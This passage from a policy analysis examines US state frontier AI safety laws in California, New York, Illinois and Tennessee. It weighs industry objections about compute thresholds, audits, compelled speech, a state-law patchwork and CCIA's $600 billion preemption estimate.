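In a letter, the AI Alliance called thresholds like the bills' 10^26 operations "a bad proxy for actual risk". It argued that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power, so a fixed threshold misses a growing share of capable models. It said smaller, more efficient models were already competing with the largest ones.

A fixed threshold can also cover more models than lawmakers intended. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reported only a handful of models above the threshold in July 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those later models may be ordinary for their time.

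Lawmakers use computing power anyway because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Tests of what a model can do come later, and experts may disagree about the results. In the enacted laws, the threshold determines which developers have to assess their models for danger, not which models are dangerous. SB 315 also counts the computing power a developer spends improving a model after the original training run, which covers some of the newer methods.

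If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is a broader law, which the AI Alliance did not want. Still, the compute threshold has the weakness it criticized, since a developer that stays below 10^26 operations has no duties, however capable its model is. The $500 million revenue threshold leaves another gap, because revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance but is a poor measure of its technology. Under SB 315, a developer with $100 million in revenue and a very capable frontier model would not need a safety framework or an audit. Legislators accepted that gap to spare small companies.

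### Startups and open-source developers

Despite these exemptions, opponents regularly describe the bills as a threat to small companies. On April 6, 2026, NetChoice (2026) told a Tennessee Senate committee about a Nashville health care startup with a dozen employees and $3 million in early funding. It said SB 2171 would force the startup to hire outside auditors and write catastrophic risk assessments. In Illinois, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the campaign group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers.

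Most of these examples conflict with the size thresholds. The table lists the Tennessee thresholds from the amended bill, as reported in StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026).

| Example | Who gave it | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nashville health care startup with $3 million in funding | NetChoice, on Tennessee's SB 2171 | No. Frontier duties started above $500 million in revenue, and chatbot duties at $25 million in revenue and 1 million monthly users |
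| School tutoring company with 40 employees | NetChoice, on Tennessee's SB 2171 | Only if it reached both chatbot thresholds |
| Startup with no lawyers that must pay for an audit | Kudon, on Illinois's SB 315 | No. Audits apply above $500 million in revenue |
| Startup that adapts someone else's frontier model | Kudon, on Illinois's SB 315 | Possibly, but without the framework or audit duties |

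NetChoice knew about Tennessee's thresholds, since its March testimony had described the chatbot rules as applying to operators "above a defined revenue and user threshold". A tutoring company with 40 employees could conceivably have $25 million in revenue and a million monthly users, but only if it were very successful. Realistically, neither set of rules would have covered the health care startup.

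Kudon's point about adapted models has more basis in the text of SB 315, which counts both the original training and later modifications toward the 10^26 threshold. A startup that made small changes to a very large open model might worry that it had become a frontier developer, although the more natural reading is that a company has to use that much computing power itself. Even if the startup did qualify, its main duties would be modest. It would have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. The fines in the law's main penalty section apply only to large developers.

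He also argued that the $500 million revenue threshold would come to seem low as the industry grew. That may be true, and more companies will exceed the threshold if the state never raises it. But even a young company with that much revenue can afford lawyers.

The thresholds do not address claims that the bills would harm businesses indirectly. NetChoice described a Knoxville accountant who uses AI for bookkeeping and could lose features if a large provider disabled them in Tennessee. The AI Alliance feared that developers would stop offering open models in New York, leaving startups there to pay for alternatives or use outdated models.

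Such a withdrawal is less plausible under the laws in force than under the first RAISE Act, which could have penalized a developer for the release itself. A developer can release an open model in Illinois if it publishes the required documents and follows its own framework. Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. Leaving all three would be expensive, so a threat to do so would be less believable than a threat to leave only Tennessee.

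### Vague terms

Opponents say the bills rely on words that no one can measure, so companies can't know how to comply. The AI Alliance complained that New York's bill required a safety protocol without clear standards for a satisfactory one. NetChoice (2026), testifying against SB 315 on May 26, 2026, asked whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe would count as reasonable. It also asked how much supervision made human oversight "meaningful", and whether a person would have to review every decision or every tenth one.

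Parts of this testimony did not match the bill. NetChoice objected that SB 315 barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and defined a "child safety risk" involving severe emotional distress. Neither provision is in the frontier model rules that the Illinois General Assembly passed the next day, or in the version that the Senate sponsor filed on May 11. The first resembles language in the original RAISE Act, and the second closely matches Tennessee's SB 2171. NetChoice may have worked from another draft or reused arguments from its testimony elsewhere.

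SB 315 uses the phrase "no meaningful human oversight" in its definition of catastrophic risk, where it limits which crimes and cyberattacks count. A developer unsure what the phrase means could cover the doubtful cases in its framework. That would add some work, but it is a smaller problem than being unable to tell whether a release is legal.

Other terms are open to interpretation. Developers must publish a new transparency report when they "substantially" modify a model, and Crowell & Moring noted that the law does not define the word. Lawmakers could replace such terms with exact technical rules, but those would go out of date quickly and give developers less freedom to choose their own methods. The enacted laws mostly let each developer set its own thresholds and then require it to follow them. This reduces uncertainty for companies but lets them write much of the standard they must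 meet.

### The fight over audits in Illinois

The most concrete dispute over standards concerned SB 315's audit rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, required large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2027 and required the auditor to follow "best practices". It did not specify who was qualified to be an auditor. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, told a committee that he saw nothing in the text to stop his next-door neighbor from being one.

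Lawmakers took the criticism seriously. Following requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency, they added qualifications and procedures and moved the start date to January 1, 2028. The final clause requires:

- an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety
- no financial interest between auditor and developer, and no payment that depends on the result
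- access to unredacted documents, under security rules that the developer may set
- a report on whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's framework and disclosure rules, and on its internal controls
- publication of a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days after the developer receives it

The amended clause also required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which gave opponents something new to object to. On May 20, TechNet was still objecting to the lack of national standards. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 the next day.

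In testimony to the House Executive Committee five days later, NetChoice argued that no recognized standards, certification or licensing existed for audits of frontier model safety, so developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits". A developer that failed to arrange an audit could face a penalty, which NetChoice put at up to $3 million. That is the maximum for a repeat violation, and the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The amount depends on severity, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

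NetChoice asked the committee to oppose the bill or at least remove the audit provisions. As an alternative, it suggested an independent study of whether qualified auditors and technical standards existed or could realistically develop. Any audit duty would take effect only after the study was complete and the necessary auditors and standards were in place. This was more constructive than outright rejection, but it set no deadline, so developers that disliked audits would have had little reason to help create the standards that would trigger them.

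Didech answered that auditors did exist, pointing to small specialist firms and accounting firms (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported a suggestion that developers could also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of research organizations that test AI models, including METR, Transluce and Averi.

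These answers deal with the shortage of auditors better than with the lack of standards. Under SB 315, an auditor would check whether the developer published what it had to and followed its own framework. NetChoice wrote as if the auditor would have to certify that a model posed no unreasonable risk, which would be very hard without an agreed method. Accountants and security auditors regularly check companies against their own written procedures, so a frontier audit could use some of the same methods. But an auditor would still need technical judgment to decide whether, for example, a developer had really carried out the biological weapons tests it had promised.

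When the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required outside auditors to examine large public companies' internal controls over financial reporting, no detailed standard for those examinations existed. The act also created a board with the power to write one, and the board did so within two years. The Illinois bill didn't assign anyone to write a standard. NetChoice was therefore right that the bill had a gap, but the precedent suggests that lawmakers could have filled it without postponing audits indefinitely.

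Unlike NetChoice, OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support of the bill, even though they are among the companies that would have to pay for the audits. OpenAI wanted California, New York and Illinois to develop matching rules that could serve as a national standard in practice. It published its Frontier Governance Framework, written to fit the three states' laws, on the day the Illinois House voted. However, WIRED reported that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm.

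NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress all opposed SB 315, according to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Kudon, whose criticism was narrower, told Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*, that everything in the law except the audits was "defensible and very close" to California's SB 53. Critics also saw the large companies' support as a sign that the law suited those companies and would create barriers for newcomers. The revenue threshold weakens this argument, because a newcomer would not need an audit until it had become large.

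The House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 on May 27, the day after NetChoice submitted its testimony, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law kept the audit rule and its reference to generally accepted standards. Two days after the signing, Crowell & Moring advised developers to start identifying qualified evaluators and working out what "a credible audit engagement would require", so the audit method was apparently still unsettled. Developers, evaluators and accountants have until January 2028 to agree on one. The state's first required report on the law, which may recommend changes, is due a year later.

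### Compelled speech and Tennessee's SB 2171

NetChoice opposed Tennessee's SB 2171, citing the First Amendment's limits on the government's power to make people speak. The bill, introduced by Republican legislators Jason Zachary and Ken Yeager, originally required large frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and large chatbot providers to publish plans for protecting children.

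NetChoice argued that requirements to publish safety plans were "mandates to speak". It said a plan explaining how a company sets its risk thresholds or organizes its internal oversight expresses the company's judgment and goes well beyond stating simple facts. The requirements are worded almost identically in SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315, so a court that accepted the argument could endanger all three laws.

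When a law compels speech, courts usually require the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly written to achieve it. Businesses get less protection when they describe what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. Many ordinary disclosure rules depend on this easier test.

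NetChoice relied on *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required licensed pregnancy centers opposed to abortion to tell clients about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply a test that is easier for the state to meet, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own and because abortion was a controversial subject. It also said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, so a state could cite the same case to defend an AI safety law.

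A closer precedent comes from a NetChoice lawsuit challenging a California law that required online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content. In August 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on a contested matter and pushed them to restrict lawful speech. The next month, the same court sided with X against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

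Both rulings help NetChoice because they concerned laws that, like the frontier laws, required companies to write reports on topics the state chose. But the court objected to the kind of opinion the state was demanding, and in NetChoice's case it suggested that a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be permissible. A plan for preventing theft of a model, or for testing whether it can help build a nerve agent, has little to do with which opinions people may read online. A state could also argue that the law requires companies to describe what they actually do, which is a matter of fact. The summaries of risk assessments are harder to defend on that ground because they include the company's judgment of how serious a danger is.

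Yeager answered at a Senate hearing that his bill "does not tell AI companies what to say" and only required them to be open about how they protected children. The remark appears in Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), an automated summary of the hearing. A safety plan does differ from a warning scripted by the state, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the court blocked the California reporting requirement even though the companies wrote those reports in their own words.

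NetChoice's record in court makes its warnings credible, although it doesn't always win. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court agreed that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange posts. But it set aside the lower courts' rulings on the Florida and Texas laws because neither court had properly considered everything each law covered. A challenge to an entire frontier safety law would face the same difficulty, since some of the law's duties, such as protecting whistleblowers, have little to do with compelled publication. In 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a social media age-verification law while NetChoice's case against it continued.

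NetChoice continues to bring compelled speech cases. On November 13, 2026, it sued New York over a law that requires warning messages on websites (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). Its online list of lawsuits then had 27 entries. None of the California or New York entries concerns SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and an entry called *NetChoice v. Illinois* does not name the law at issue. The list covers only NetChoice's own cases, so it does not rule out a suit by a developer or another group. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also raised a compelled speech claim when it sued California in December 2025 over a different law, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data.

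On April 7, the day after NetChoice's second letter, the Tennessee Senate Commerce and Labor Committee removed the bill's duties on frontier developers and kept the child safety plans for large chatbots. The narrowed bill advanced by 6 votes to 3. Yeager said that the White House had suggested a smaller scope. StateScoop reported that Andrew Doris of the nonprofit Secure AI Project also told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and given feedback that shaped the text.

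The change may have helped the bill politically but made it more vulnerable to a legal challenge. The Trump administration had said that states could still pass some protections for children. But NetChoice had already persuaded a court to block the California reports, and a plan about what a chatbot might say to a child is closer to those reports than a plan about weapons or stolen models is.

On April 15, the Senate sent its version back to committee. The House passed the narrowed bill 94 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but the Senate never voted on it. The legislature adjourned on April 24, and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the bill as dead from that date. Legislators were still willing to regulate AI. In the same session they passed the CHAT Act, a separate chatbot safety bill, with no votes against it in either chamber, as AI Law Wiki's *News State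 AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reported. NetChoice got the result it wanted on SB 2171, but because the White House also intervened, it is hard to tell how much NetChoice's testimony contributed.

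## The argument against a patchwork of state rules

Opponents of state AI bills argue that differing state laws together create a burden that no single law would, and that Congress should replace them with one national rule. This patchwork argument is weak against the frontier safety laws, because only three states have passed a full frontier safety law and a developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest version of each duty. The argument is stronger against state rules on chatbots and automated decisions, which apply to many more companies and vary more. CCIA produced the best-known estimate of the patchwork's cost, $600 billion, by attributing to preemption all the economic growth from AI in one forecast through 2035.

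The argument combines several claims that need to be tested separately. Opponents point to the large number of state bills and argue that the bills conflict, that more bills mean higher compliance costs, and that small firms suffer most. Some add that California effectively sets the rules for every other state. They conclude that Congress should step in.

### How many state laws there are

State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Every state considered at least one bill and 40 states passed at least one. CCIA took its data from a National Conference of State Legislatures list last updated on July 10, so its count excludes California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 laws for the whole year,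 according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by the center's director, Scott Babwah Brennen (2026).

Supporters of preemption usually cite the number of bills rather than the number of laws. An article on the legal site Lawfare cited about 1,000 pending bills when it called on Congress to prevent "conflicting and costly" state and local policies. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup group Engine, counts more than 1,500 bills in 45 states that year. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 and spoke of fifty states going in fifty directions, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank.

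Companies have to obey only the bills that pass, although trade associations have to track all of them. Many of the enacted laws put no duties on private companies. The most common subject in 2025 was government's own use of AI, with 223 bills, according to the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*. Hayden's list of enacted laws includes 43 about budgets, such as one that pays consultants to study whether AI could make Kansas's government more efficient.

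The counts shrink quickly as the definition narrows. The table also uses a count of bills aimed at the private sector from *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

| What is counted, for 2025 | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced | 1,134 | CCIA |
| Bills introduced that concern the private sector | 589 | IAPP |
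| AI laws enacted in the full year | 159 | Brennen |
| Enacted laws that directly regulate AI companies | 26 | Hayden |
| Frontier safety laws | 2 | Brennen |

These figures come from trackers that use different definitions, so the rows are not exact subsets of the ones above them. But no plausible definition would raise the number of frontier laws from two to hundreds. Illinois added a third in 2026, and Connecticut passed only the whistleblower protections from the same template.

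People with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions about the figure of 1,000 state AI bills. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* that at most about 40 proposals a year matter for frontier development, and that most of those will fail. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* that the figure was accurate but needed "some nuance". The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports that Ball considered only a few dozen of the bills substantive regulation.

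CCIA's own table also shows that three Republican-led states enacted about a quarter of the 131 laws. Texas enacted 12, and North Dakota and Utah enacted 10 each, though none of the three has a frontier safety law. These figures complicate the common view that Democratic states are the ones overregulating the industry.

CCIA warned that each state might pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws", until the market fragmented. The first half of 2026 does not fit that forecast. Brennen counted 109 new laws in 29 states by July 1, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have kept some states from acting, so the slowdown might not last if that pressure eased.

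### One developer under three laws

Frontier developers are the easiest case for testing whether the laws conflict, because there are only three laws to compare. For example, a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, earns $2 billion a year and sells access to the model nationwide qualifies as a large frontier developer in all three states. The table sets out that company's main duties under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and SB 315 as the Illinois General Assembly drafted it.

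| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Ten topics | Same ten topics, "in detail" | Same ten topics |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
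| Warning of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Ownership statement and fee | None | Statement every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Statement every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
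| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Most of the duties that California and New York impose are the same. Both states list the ten topics a safety framework must address in the same order and in nearly the same words, so a company can write one framework and publish it once, as OpenAI did. New York's legislators also reused California's formal finding that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily.

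The states set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a developer can meet them all with one report, so the differences don't create extra work. If a company learns on a Monday morning that someone stole its model and that a person was injured as a result, New York and Illinois require a report by Thursday morning, while California allows 15 days. The company can write one account on Thursday morning and send it to four offices: California's emergency services office, a unit of New York's Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general.

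A few requirements apply in only some of the states and add work for developers. Illinois's audit adds the most. Illinois also requires some risk summaries to be machine-readable. New York and Illinois both require privately held developers to list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, and charge $1,000 a day for failing to file, but their renewal schedules differ. A developer could meet each of these requirements without breaking either of the other laws.

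The differences between state laws can look larger than they are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists an anonymous reporting process for employees, with monthly updates, among the ways Illinois went beyond California. California's SB 53 already requires the same process, including the monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors.

None of the duties in the table creates a conflict in the strict sense, in which obeying one law means breaking another. Each law also provides a partial safeguard against future conflicts by letting a developer redact its published documents where another state's law or a federal law requires it.

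Three laws still cost a company more than one, even where the wording is identical. If the company broke its own framework, all three attorneys general could sue over the same conduct. The maximum penalties would total $3 million for a first violation in each state and $7 million for a repeat violation in each, which are modest sums for a company with $2 billion in revenue. It would be a bigger concern if officials in the three states interpreted a phrase such as "substantially modified" differently, because the company would have to follow the broadest reading.

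The laws could also diverge. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. New York's new office can consider adding reporting requirements through regulation, without a vote of the legislature. If one state raised the 10^26 threshold and the others kept it, the three laws would no longer cover the same developers.

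Lawyers have described the result in opposite ways. Levi and colleagues wrote that Illinois had added to "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the three states had created "a de facto national compliance standard". The firm's description fits the laws' texts better, and is more striking because the firm has worked for NetChoice. But each new law has so far been stricter than California's in some respect, so the standard has become more demanding as states have joined.

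Compliance costs depend mainly on how many distinct requirements the state laws contain and how strict the strictest one is, rather than on the number of laws. If ten more states copied Illinois's law exactly, a company would file the same documents in ten more places and pay ten more fees, but its main costs, which are testing models, securing them and hiring an auditor, would barely change. Costs would rise much faster if each state required a different test or a separate audit.

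New York's RAISE Act originally differed much more from California's law. The law firm Morrison Foerster said in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the rewritten version could ease some of the difficulty of complying in several states.

### Where state rules vary more

The patchwork argument is stronger for chatbots. Legislatures introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in 2026 and had enacted 14 by July, according to Brennen. Most built on 2025 laws in California and New York that require warnings that a chatbot is not human and safeguards against self-harm. But Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight. A small chatbot company might therefore need to verify users' ages in one state and redesign its sign-up page for another.

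States have also passed many rules on automated decisions. Hayden counted 26 laws in 14 states on high-risk automated decisions and algorithmic discrimination, passed between 2023 and 2025. They cover uses as different as hiring, health insurance and facial recognition. Many businesses buy software for these purposes, so the laws reach far beyond the companies that train frontier models. The pressure has eased somewhat because Colorado replaced the broadest of these laws in 2026.

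Hayden nevertheless disputes that the country has a patchwork. Of 276 AI laws enacted in those three years, only 33 put specific duties on companies that develop or deploy AI, and those came from 12 states. Hayden sees a growing consensus on subjects such as transparency and safety. That consensus is about which problems deserve attention, though, and two states can agree that chatbots endanger children but still require incompatible age checks. Hayden favors a narrow form of preemption that would let states keep stronger protections for children and consumers.

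As an example of conflicting state rules, CCIA's fiscal analysis describes a company whose California and Texas offices could not work together because the two states had different rules for an AI tool, but it names no pair of laws that would cause this. *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* asks critics to identify actual contradictions instead of implying them through the number of bills, which CCIA's example does not do. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guide to the year's bills, also acknowledges that legislators "often borrow or mimic" bills from elsewhere.

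### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, Congress was considering adding preemption of state AI laws to its annual defense bill. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, argued that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 through 2035. He attributed $39 billion of that to cheaper government contracts and $561 billion to higher tax revenue.

The contracts estimate starts with the roughly $126 billion a year that the government spends on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or about $1.3 trillion over ten years. A CCIA report had found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive on average. Wagener assumed that uniform national rules would increase the use of AI by 20%. Multiplying the two percentages gave a 3% gain in productivity, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

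Wagener gave no source for the 20%. The multiplication also works only if an extra 20% of all workers start using AI. If 40% of workers already used it and their number rose by a fifth, to 48%, the productivity gain would be 1.2% and the saving about $16 billion. Even that saving would require contractors to pass the whole gain on to the government as lower prices.

The tax estimate, which makes up 94% of the total, uses a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an economic research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The group expects AI to raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. Wagener spread the increase evenly over ten years, starting at 0.15% of GDP in 2026. Based on the Congressional Budget Office's projections, the extra output would reach $659 billion in 2035 and total about $3.2 trillion over the decade. Federal revenue has averaged 17.3% of GDP, and that share of the extra output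 is about $561 billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 1.5% is a forecast of what AI, not preemption, will add to the economy, as Knowledge at Wharton explains. CCIA compared GDP with the full gain, which it labeled "GDP With Federal Preemption", to GDP with none of it. The result is right only if state laws would otherwise cancel the whole gain for ten years. CCIA itself claims less than that, writing that without preemption the adoption of AI "would likely slow significantly".

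A more realistic calculation would count only the part of AI's gain that depends on preemption. Nobody knows how large that part is, but the total is proportional to it:

| Growth from preemption, as a share of the forecast gain from AI | Added federal revenue, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| 100% (CCIA's calculation) | $561 billion |
| 20% | $112 billion |
| 10% | $56 billion |
| 1% | $6 billion |

The 20% row is a useful comparison because it matches the increase in AI use that Wagener assumed for government contractors. Applying that assumption to the whole economy would have cut the tax estimate by four fifths. The share attributable to frontier safety laws would be smaller still, because these laws do not restrict AI use by accountants or hospitals.

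CCIA's earlier estimate shows how much the result depends on method. *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, May 2025) put the savings at up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from contracts and $204 billion from taxes. Its contracts figure was higher than the November version's because it assumed that AI users were 25% more productive. For taxes, it used a Goldman Sachs forecast and treated the gain as a flat $120 billion of output a year, whereas the November version let the gain build up. Mainly because of that change, and not because of any action by the states, the tax estimate nearly tripled in six months.

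The Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 outlook projects that AI will make productivity grow 0.1 percentage point faster, according to *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, by the center-left think tank Third Way. An updated version of CCIA's calculation that added the full 1.5% to these projections would therefore count some of AI's benefit twice.

Wagener also assumed that extra output would be taxed at the usual rate, but AI could change who earns the income. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reported on a model by a team at Yale. In the model, federal revenue in 2030 hardly changed when AI raised growth only slowly, but it rose by $216 billion when growth was rapid and workers' share of income fell. CCIA's figure for 2030, $47 billion, falls between the two. The Yale model is independent of the industry, but it estimates the effect of AI and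 does not isolate the effect of preemption.

CCIA was still citing the $600 billion figure in Washington a year after its publication. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the figure rested on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity rather than an independent estimate. The figure also leaves out any benefits of the state laws that preemption would remove, so it cannot show that preemption is worthwhile even if the savings are right.

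Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that a California privacy rule on algorithms will cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. That is the cost of one rule in one state, so it doesn't measure the cost of inconsistency between states. If Congress adopted the same rule for the whole country, the inconsistency would disappear, but the cost would probably rise. To measure the cost of a patchwork, a study would have to compare what companies spend under differing rules with what they would spend under one equally strict rule.

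### Small firms and California's influence

Reading a statute and working out whether it applies costs a company with ten employees about as much as one with ten thousand, so differing state laws are a heavier burden on small firms, which have less revenue to cover the expense. Crenshaw reports that 65% of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws, and that a third may scale back. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended a moratorium on state laws as a way to help small companies rather than the largest ones, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

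The survey, though, measures worry rather than spending, and it covers AI laws in general. The frontier laws exempt small businesses from audits and safety frameworks, so a small business that worries about conflicting versions of either has misunderstood those laws. Engine argues more carefully that the problem for startups is inconsistent rules across many states rather than any single law. That argument applies well to a startup selling chatbots or hiring software.

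In its 2025 guide, CCIA complained that SB 53 "inappropriately focuses on large developers" and overlooks small companies that can build powerful models. The criticism has some merit, but extending the law to small developers would create the same burden that opponents of a patchwork warn about. CCIA could avoid this contradiction by proposing a different test, such as one based on what a model can do, but small companies would then have to pay for the testing.

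Critics argue that California's market is too large for companies to leave. A developer may find it easier to follow California's rules everywhere than to offer a different product there, so people in other states end up living under rules made by legislators they did not elect. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, describes this as one of the main arguments for a uniform federal law.

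The complaint that California sets AI rules for the whole country is hard to combine with the claim that fifty different rules will divide the market. If companies follow California's law nationwide, they have a single rulebook. Other states can still add requirements, as Illinois did with audits, so both problems can exist to some degree. But they partly offset each other, so counting both in full exaggerates the total harm.

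The concern about democracy remains even if compliance costs little. A voter in Texas has no say over SB 53 but may still see its effects in the models that California companies sell. Those effects are limited so far, because the law mainly requires companies to publish and report information. A California law that barred the release of a model, as SB 1047 could have done, would affect people in other states much more. Governor Gavin Newsom presented California's influence as an advantage. He described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

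### The Commerce Clause

The patchwork argument also has a legal form, based on what lawyers call the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that this limits state laws even where Congress has passed none. If a court found that a state AI law violated this limit, opponents would not need Congress to act. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and named this as one possible ground. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the White House had given no sign of having sued a state over such a law.

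The main recent precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers said it would force them to change their barns nationwide, which is similar to the complaint that SB 53 sets rules for the whole country.

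The producers lost. They had conceded that California treated its own farmers and outsiders alike, which removed the strongest ground for a challenge. They instead asked the Supreme Court to strike down nearly any state law whose practical effect is to control business in other states, and the Court refused. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that companies selling in several states must normally follow the laws of each. The producers' rule would have endangered many ordinary state laws, because such laws often influence what happens elsewhere.

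The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The justices divided on this claim. Some thought judges could not sensibly weigh the cost of new barns against a moral objection to cruelty, and some thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Four would have let the claim continue. The balancing test survived, so AI developers could still use it.

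The frontier laws look fairly safe under these precedents because they apply the same thresholds to developers from every state, and California's law falls mainly on California companies. One small exception is that New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges "in New York State" but not at a university in Massachusetts. Few universities could afford to train a frontier model, so the exemption is unlikely to matter much.

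Under the balancing test, a state could point to benefits that judges easily understand, such as preventing mass deaths. A developer challenging the law would have to show that the burden on interstate commerce from publishing a framework and filing reports far outweighs those benefits. Opponents could reply that the benefits are speculative. They would have a better case against a law that blocked a model's release nationwide than against one that required a report.

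The Supreme Court has sometimes struck down a state law because it conflicted with another state's. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck driving through both states had to stop and change its equipment. The Court struck down the Illinois rule. A developer that could show a similar conflict between two AI laws might win, particularly if it persuaded a court that online services link the states as trucks and railways do. The three frontier laws do not currently conflict in this way.

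AI developers have one argument that the pork producers lacked. California regulated meat sold within its borders, but the frontier laws also cover a developer's internal use of a model before it has sold anything. If New York tried to apply its law to internal use entirely in California, the developer could argue that New York was directly regulating conduct in another state. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which reduces the risk of such a challenge but does not remove it.

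### Precedents from the internet

Supporters of preemption often compare AI with the early internet. In the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, Congress barred states for three years from newly taxing internet access or imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. The law is a useful precedent for a moratorium because Congress restrained the states without replacing their taxes with a federal one.

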